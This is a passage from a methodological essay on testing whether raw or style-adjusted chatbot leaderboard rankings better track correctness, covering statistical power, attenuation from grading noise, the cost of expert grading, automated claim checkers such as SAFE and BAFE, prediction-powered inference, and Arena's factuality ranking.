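| 20 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| 100 | 0.00 to +0.10 |

The test would need about 200 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These figures are optimistic because they assume that models are independent, but most developers have several closely related models on a leaderboard.

Single correlations can be just as uncertain. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports an interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a widely used automatic score for summaries. The paper narrowed such intervals by calculating the automatic scores on a full test set, not just on the part that people had judged. Leaderboard rankings already have that advantage because they use all the votes.

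Another option is to compare the rankings pair by pair and give less weight to near ties. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes a score for this called Soft Pairwise Accuracy. For each pair of models, a statistical test turns the experts' grades into a p-value. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first model is better, and a value near 1 is strong evidence that it is worse. A second p-value comes from the ranking being evaluated, and the pair scores 1 minus the difference between the two p-values.

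If the experts' value for A against B is 0.01, a ranking with a value of 0.95 scores 0.06 on this pair and a ranking with 0.10 scores 0.91. A near tie in the wrong order, such as 0.45 against 0.55, still scores 0.90. This scoring is fairer than counting every reversed pair equally, but pairs on which both rankings agree still make up most of the average. The swapped pairs should therefore be the main result, and the leaderboard-wide figures should support it.

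### Random noise and style bias in the grades

Random noise in the grades lowers their correlation with any ranking. It comes from experts' slips and from the luck of which prompts were in the sample. The *reliability* of the models' accuracy figures is the share of the variation between models that is real rather than noise. The correlation that the publisher will see is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

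If the true correlation is 0.80 and the reliability is 0.70, the observed correlation is 0.80 × √0.70, or about 0.67. Statisticians call this reduction *attenuation*. A publisher that saw 0.67 might wrongly conclude that its ranking was a mediocre guide to correctness.

The publisher can estimate reliability by splitting the prompts into two random halves and correlating the models' accuracies in one half with those in the other. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.54 between the halves means a reliability of about 0.70. Agreement between experts on single answers is a different measure and can be much lower. In the study by Riley and colleagues, the system rankings from pairs of English–Chinese translators had an average rank correlation of 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

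Random noise in the grades multiplies both rankings' correlations with the grades by the same factor, so it shrinks the difference between them but doesn't reverse it. Style bias in the grades can reverse it, as a simple model shows. In this model, correctness, style and everything else that voters care about vary independently across chatbots, each with a standard deviation of 1. The raw score is correctness plus 0.5 times style plus 0.6 times everything else, and the adjusted score leaves out the style term.

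| Expert grades | Correlation with raw | Correlation with adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Correctness with random noise, reliability 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus 0.2 times style | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Correctness plus 0.5 times style | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The adjusted ranking is by construction the better guide to correctness, but the raw ranking matches the experts' grades more closely once the experts give style 40% of the weight that voters give it. The raw ranking's correlation with the grades also rises from 0.79 to 0.88 as the grades get worse, so a high correlation doesn't show that the grades are sound. More prompts would reduce the noise but not this bias.

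### What each result allows one to conclude

Before grading starts, the publisher should write down what it will conclude from each possible result for the swapped pairs. It also needs to set a margin, such as 2 points, below which a gap in accuracy is too small to matter.

| Result | What the publisher can conclude | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The more accurate models are those the adjusted ranking puts first | The adjusted ranking follows correctness better on these pairs and prompts | Whether experts wrongly fail more long answers than short ones |
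| The more accurate models are those the raw ranking puts first | The adjustment may have removed real quality along with bias, which is *over-adjustment* | Whether experts miss more errors in polished answers |
| Neither, because the whole interval for the gap lies within the margin | Correctness gives no reason to prefer either ranking | Whether individual pairs have large gaps in opposite directions |
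| Inconclusive, because the interval includes zero and also gaps larger than the margin | Nothing about which ranking is better | How many more prompts would be necessary |

Grades that support the adjusted ranking deserve more trust than grades that support the raw ranking, because experts are more likely to be swayed toward polished answers than against them, and that bias would favor the raw ranking. If the grades do support the raw ranking, the publisher should correct each model's error rate for missed errors before blaming the adjustment.

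Reporting an inconclusive result as "no difference" can be misleading. Even if the observed gap is exactly zero, showing that two models are within 2 points of each other takes at least 2,100 prompts when 22% are discordant. With 478 prompts, the interval would extend about 4 points either side of zero, and a gap that large could easily matter to readers.

Even if the adjustment goes too far, the raw ranking may still be wrong, and the publisher could remove only part of the measured style advantage. Model B leads by 0.20 in β before adjustment and trails by 0.15 after it, a change of 0.35, so the two models swap places once the publisher removes 57% of the advantage. If A is really more accurate, removing either 60% or 100% puts the pair in the right order, and grades for A and B alone aren't enough to tell which amount is better.

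Other pairs swap order at different shares of the adjustment. If the grades match the adjusted order for pairs that swap at a small share and the raw order for pairs that swap at a large one, the adjustment is in the right direction but too large. In the earlier algebra, the regression removes b + c, where b is the voters' taste for length and c is the real quality that comes with length, when it should remove only b. The right share is then b / (b + c), which can't be calculated from the votes. Estimating it requires grades for many pairs, and the publisher must test the chosen share on new prompts because it was chosen to fit the existing grades.

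## What a judgment costs and how to need fewer

The cost of an expert's judgment includes more than the minutes spent grading, because the publisher also has to find experts, train them and check their work:

cost = (1 + fee) × [(minutes / 60) × hourly rate + fixed costs / number of judgments]

At $100 an hour, four minutes of grading costs $6.67 and twenty minutes costs $33.33. A recruitment platform adds a percentage fee, and there are also fixed costs for recruiting, training and checks such as planted errors.

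### What studies have paid

Few studies report both pay and time, and even fewer paid specialists to grade whole answers for correctness. In a fairly close example, Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour to split chatbot biographies into claims and check them against Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4, or 10 to 16 minutes of work at those rates. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model, so each claim cost 10 to 15 cents. Checking claims against Wikipedia takes no professional training, so a publisher can expect to pay more for a specialist such as a pharmacist.

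Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI found that professionals took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of AI work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. They estimated the cost at $86 per review by multiplying the time by the median US wage in each occupation, and they say this probably understates the cost of hiring professionals as experienced as theirs.

Medicine has the most published figures, but they cover several kinds of work. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues paid doctors $65 a session to rate chatbot replies to simulated users with psychiatric problems. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, physicians wrote and reviewed test cases. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics for medical documentation,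 and in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), nurses and a doctor wrote replies to patients. Some of the figures below are calculated from the others.

| Study | Task | Time per item | Cost per item | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Check every claim in a biography | 10–16 minutes | $4 | $15–25 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Review a piece of professional work | 109 minutes | $86 | $47 |
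| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Rate one chatbot reply for risk | 1.4 minutes | $4 | $177 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Review a test case | 15 minutes (planned) | ¥2,700 | ¥10,750 |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Write a rubric | 17.7 minutes | $29.50 | $100 |
| *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* | Write a reply to a patient | 6 minutes (estimated) | $5 | $50 |

The Japanese rate is about $70 at 150 yen to the dollar, so assuming $100 an hour is reasonable for clinicians. It is a guess for lawyers and programmers, because none of these studies gives a separate rate for them. A publisher should get quotes for each field and treat an annotation company's figure as a sales offer rather than as evidence of how long the experts will work.

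The lowest price is from *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where an expert received $10 for scoring nine texts, or $1.11 per text. At $100 an hour, $10 buys six minutes, or 40 seconds per text. Even at $25 an hour, each text would get less than three minutes. The 36 experts had a background in writing and at least a bachelor's degree, and many were still students. They were told to check any facts, but the score mostly covered language, structure and emotional effect, so a publisher shouldn't use this price to budget for correctness grades.

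Hiring graders at a low hourly rate can waste money when the questions are hard. GPQA, the set of graduate-level science problems from which GPQA Diamond comes, offers four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field averaged over 30 minutes per question, with free use of the web, and got 34% right, only 9 points above guessing. Specialists got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognized as flawed.

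### A budget for Models A and B

The comparison of Models A and B needs 478 prompts. Two experts grade each model's answer to every prompt, for a total of 1,912 gradings. At 4 minutes each, the gradings take about 127 hours and cost about $12,750 at $100 an hour. Sending 15% of the answers to a third expert for adjudication adds about $950. If each grading takes 20 minutes, the combined cost of grading and adjudication rises from about $13,700 to about $68,500.

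For the rest of the budget, suppose that each expert spends 5 minutes listing the key facts for a prompt, and that 20 experts each get three hours of paid training and testing. Suppose also that specialists spend half an hour preparing each of 100 answers with planted errors, that two experts grade each of these answers, and that the platform charges 20%.

| Item | 4 minutes per grading | 20 minutes per grading |
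|---|---|---|
| Two experts for every answer | $12,750 | $63,750 |
| Third expert for 15% of answers | $950 | $4,750 |
| Lists of key facts | $7,950 | $7,950 |
| Training and testing | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Preparing planted errors | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Grading planted errors | $1,350 | $6,650 |
| Platform fee | $6,800 | $18,850 |
| Total | $40,800 | $112,950 |

With quick gradings, the full study costs three times as much as the ordinary gradings and adjudication alone. Leaving out the planted errors would save $6,350, but the publisher could not then tell whether the experts miss more of B's errors than of A's.

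Four minutes is probably too short. If A's answers have 4 claims and B's have 12, the minimum times suggested earlier average six minutes, and the 1,912 gradings cost about $19,100. A biography with 35 claims would take almost 20 minutes. Code can take even longer: OpenAI contractors spent about 50 minutes on each faulty program. Because long answers cost more to grade, a publisher may want to cap the time per answer, but that would leave more of the claims in long answers unchecked.

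Grading also takes longer when the experts have other jobs. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, 20 clinicians worked 919 hours over five months. At that pace, the 127 hours of quick gradings would take about three weeks, but the 637 hours needed at 20 minutes per grading would take three and a half months. By then the developers may have replaced both models. Practice may not shorten the work much, since only half of those clinicians reported getting faster.

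### Programs that check claims

Automated checking is much cheaper. A language model wrote counterparts to the $29.50 rubrics for about 2 cents each. For *JHealthBench-L*, the main automated grader made about 280,000 calls in 43 hours on a single graphics processor.

For factual claims, the best-known program is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which appeared in 2024 as a successor to the automated version of *FActScore*. It works in five steps:

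1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title.
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. It searches Google for evidence about each remaining claim, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the search results support the claim.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAFE with automated *FActScore* and with the paper's own program, BAFE. BAFE first checks a claim against a Wikipedia page and makes one Google search only if the page doesn't support it. Three annotators with full internet access labeled 786 claims from biographies, and the majority label served as the reference.

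| Program | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Computing time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore*, automated | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Human checkers cost $4 for *FActScore*. SAFE costs about an eighth of that, and BAFE costs less than a fiftieth. The times are for checking claims one after another, so checking many at once would shorten them.

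The agreement figures are less informative than the prices. Zhao and colleagues were testing their own program against its rivals, and they report agreement without separating missed errors from false alarms. A program, like an expert, can miss many of the errors and still have a high agreement rate if most of the claims are true.

Min and colleagues reported an error of less than 2% for automated *FActScore*, but this is the error in a model's average score, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out, so it can be small even with 70% agreement. The references also differ, because their annotators used only Wikipedia. For example, the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so the program rejects a correct claim that the film's page supports. Errors that cancel don't distort one model's average, but errors may not cancel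 equally for Models A and B.

A checker also needs outside evidence. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to a set of ambiguous factual questions. It marked 81% as correct without search and 64% with search, which is close to the 63% from a word-by-word comparison with reference answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges still prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The checking program should therefore not use either of the models being compared.

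### Combining many automated grades with a few expert grades

A publisher doesn't have to choose between cheap grades and good ones. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a large set of automated grades for precision and a small random sample of expert grades to correct their average bias. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* explains, the expert sample alone gives an imprecise estimate, and the automated grades alone give a biased one. The basic estimate is

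accuracy = mean automated grade over all answers + mean (expert grade − automated grade) in the sample

Suppose a program passes 80% of Model A's answers to 2,000 prompts and 81% of Model B's. Experts then grade both models' answers to 200 other prompts, drawn at random from the same source. They pass 85% of A's answers, while the program passes 82% of the same answers, so A's estimate rises by 3 points to 83%. They pass 77% of B's, while the program passes 80%, so B's estimate falls by 3 points to 78%. The corrected estimates rank A above B, reversing the order given by the program alone.

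*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. A year later they added a tuning step, PPI++, which multiplies every automated grade by a weight λ. This is the formula given earlier for rechecking the experts' own work, with a program in place of the first experts. With the best λ and a practically unlimited supply of automated grades, the variance of the estimate is

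variance = σ² (1 − ρ²) / n

Here σ² is the variance of the expert grades, n is their number, and ρ is their correlation with the automated grades. Without the program, the variance would be σ²/n. Each expert grade is therefore worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) ordinary ones:

| Correlation | Worth of an expert grade, best λ | Worth without tuning (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
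| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The last column assumes that both kinds of grade vary equally. Without tuning, adding a poor program's grades makes the estimate worse than using the experts' grades alone.

A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach. If the experts and the program each pass 80% of answers, they would have to agree on about 94% of answers to reach it. Agreement on 84% gives a correlation of only 0.50, the same as the kappa in the earlier example with those figures. For comparing two models, A and B, the relevant correlation is between the experts' lead for A on each prompt and the program's. The lead is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. This correlation may be lower than the one for single answers.

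The experts' own inconsistency also limits the gain. If two experts' grades correlate at 0.50, no program can correlate above √0.50, or 0.71, with one expert's grades unless it shares that expert's mistakes. Averaging the two experts' grades raises the reliability to 0.67 and the limit to 0.82. A program that correlates at 0.8 with the averaged grades would have to be nearly perfect.

In the running example, a correlation of 0.8 and automated grades for another 2,000 prompts would cut the number of expert-graded prompts from 478 to about 200. Those 200 prompts would need 800 gradings, which would cost about $5,350 at 4 minutes each. Running SAFE on all the answers would add about $2,150, for a total of $7,500 instead of $12,750. At 20 minutes per grading, the total would be about $28,850 instead of $63,750.

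With a correlation of 0.5, the study would still need about 378 expert-graded prompts. If each grading takes 4 minutes, paying for SAFE would use up nearly all the saving, while paying for BAFE would leave most of it. A pilot should therefore measure the correlation before the publisher reduces the number of experts.

Experts must grade a random sample of the answers. If they grade only those that look suspicious, the correction will apply to those answers and not to the whole set. A publisher can still have experts grade a larger share of the informative prompts, such as those where the program passes one model and fails the other, if it sets each prompt's chance of selection in advance and weights each grade by 1 divided by that chance. If experts grade 40% of those prompts and 10% of the others, the weights are 2.5 and 10. Changing the selection as results come in requires special methods,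 since most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a fixed sampling plan. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* provides one for leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next.

### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena now uses automated checking on a scale that experts could never match. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines preference votes with the accuracy of the models' claims. Arena produces it as follows:

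1. It draws battles at random and extracts the separate claims from both answers.
2. It keeps claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The current US president's age qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance doesn't.
3. A system of search agents, which are language models that look for evidence online, gives each claim a probability of being true.
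4. Arena calibrates these probabilities on a set of verified annotations. If claims with a raw score of 0.9 turn out to be true 80% of the time, calibration should lower the score to about 0.8.
5. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

Arena then fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to both kinds of result. It chooses the scores that minimize

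(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

plus a small technical penalty. The default weight w is 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while respecting what people prefer. The weight expresses a view about how much accuracy should count. No measurement could show that 25% is correct.

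Many answers contain nothing to check, so Arena needs a rule for abstention:

| Answers with checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The answer with the higher average probability wins |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | The answer with the claims loses |
| Neither | None, and the battle counts only through the vote |

A model therefore never loses on factuality by making no claims. Arena relies on the votes to punish models that say nothing useful.

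The agents have labeled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Having specialists label them would have cost about $1.7 million, at 30 seconds per claim and $100 an hour. Answers on the ordinary text leaderboard averaged five claims, and 87% were true. Claims about law and government were the least accurate. OpenAI's and xAI's models mostly rose or held steady as the weight on factuality increased, while Anthropic's and Google's mostly fell or held steady.

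Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores. This supports measuring correctness separately, because votes alone are a poor guide to it. The weak correlation doesn't show that voters ignore errors, because they also respond to relevance, clarity and completeness, which Arena's factuality measure doesn't cover.

Arena presents the new ranking as a more direct answer to the worry behind style adjustment, since it is based on checking for errors instead of treating style as a sign of them. Checking claims one at a time removes headers, bold text and most of the tone. But using the default version to test the raw and adjusted rankings would be circular, because three-quarters of its weight comes from votes. A publisher would have to use the scores based on factuality alone.

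Even those scores depend on the share of claims that are true rather than on a judgment of the whole answer, so a dangerous dose counts no more than a wrong date. In the earlier example, the long answer with two false claims out of 12 would beat the short one with one out of four. Longer answers can also score lower. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, the share of true claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They found little sign that one mistake led to many others, and concluded that the model ran out of facts it could state reliably.

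Arena also describes its checks as "very pedantic". If 13% of claims are false, independently of one another, about half of five-claim answers contain at least one false claim. Many of these false claims must be slips that wouldn't mislead anyone. An expert who fails answers only for material errors would pass those with only such slips, so Arena's results can't directly replace the 84% and 78% in the running example.

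### Whether models check facts better than people

Arena gives factuality priority partly because, it says, models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. This is plausible if "people" means the visitors who vote, since they rarely check dozens of claims and a search agent can look up every one. The GPQA results also show that capable people can do poorly outside their own field, even with plenty of time. In the OpenAI study of faulty code, language models found more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, but raised more false alarms.

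The evidence about specialists is weaker. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an automated judge with 27 clinicians on 488 ratings of concerning chatbot behavior. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.49 with an individual clinician's, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41. They conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician. As in the study by Chi and colleagues, closer agreement doesn't show that the judge is more accurate, because a consistent judge can still be biased. The ratings also measured risk to vulnerable users, not factual accuracy.

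Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random choices would score about 56% on their scale, so the grader's advantage over chance was about two-thirds of the experts'. They still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute. Their experts were stating preferences rather than grading correctness.

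Most of these tests used models that developers have since surpassed, so today's checkers are probably better than the ones tested. But a test that uses human labels as the truth can't show that a program is better than the labelers, since every disagreement counts against the program. To find out whether search agents check claims better than specialists, someone would have to give both the same claims, with answers established independently, and compare their detection and false-alarm rates. Arena reports no such comparison in its announcement.

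The result would probably depend on the claim. Arena defines a claim as true if credible sources on the internet support it. An agent should do well on a claim about the default setting of a software function, which the official documentation states. It may do badly where most websites repeat outdated medical advice, or where the claim is true in general but wrong for the patient in the prompt. A publisher most needs specialists for those cases.

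### When the human labels are wrong

Calibration can't make automated checks more accurate than the labels behind it. If 10% of the claims with a certain raw score are false but the annotators notice only half of the false ones, the calibrated probability that such a claim is true will be 95% instead of 90%. If the annotators miss more errors on some subjects or in some kinds of sentence, the checker's scores will be too high there as well.

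Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it treats the experts' grades as the truth. Take the earlier case in which experts miss 10% of Model A's errors and 40% of Model B's, and suppose the automated program is perfect:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accuracy, equal to the truth | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Average correction from the experts | +1.6 points | +8.8 points |
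| Estimate after correction | 85.6% | 86.8% |

The correction replaces the right order with the wrong one. More automated grades would narrow the interval around the wrong figures. Tuning λ wouldn't help either, because the estimate centers on the experts' average at any weight.

The publisher should therefore spend some of what it saves on better expert grades. With a correlation of 0.8, BAFE could check all the answers for about $300. The rest of the original $12,750 would pay for 800 expert gradings of more than nine minutes each, instead of 1,912 gradings of four minutes.
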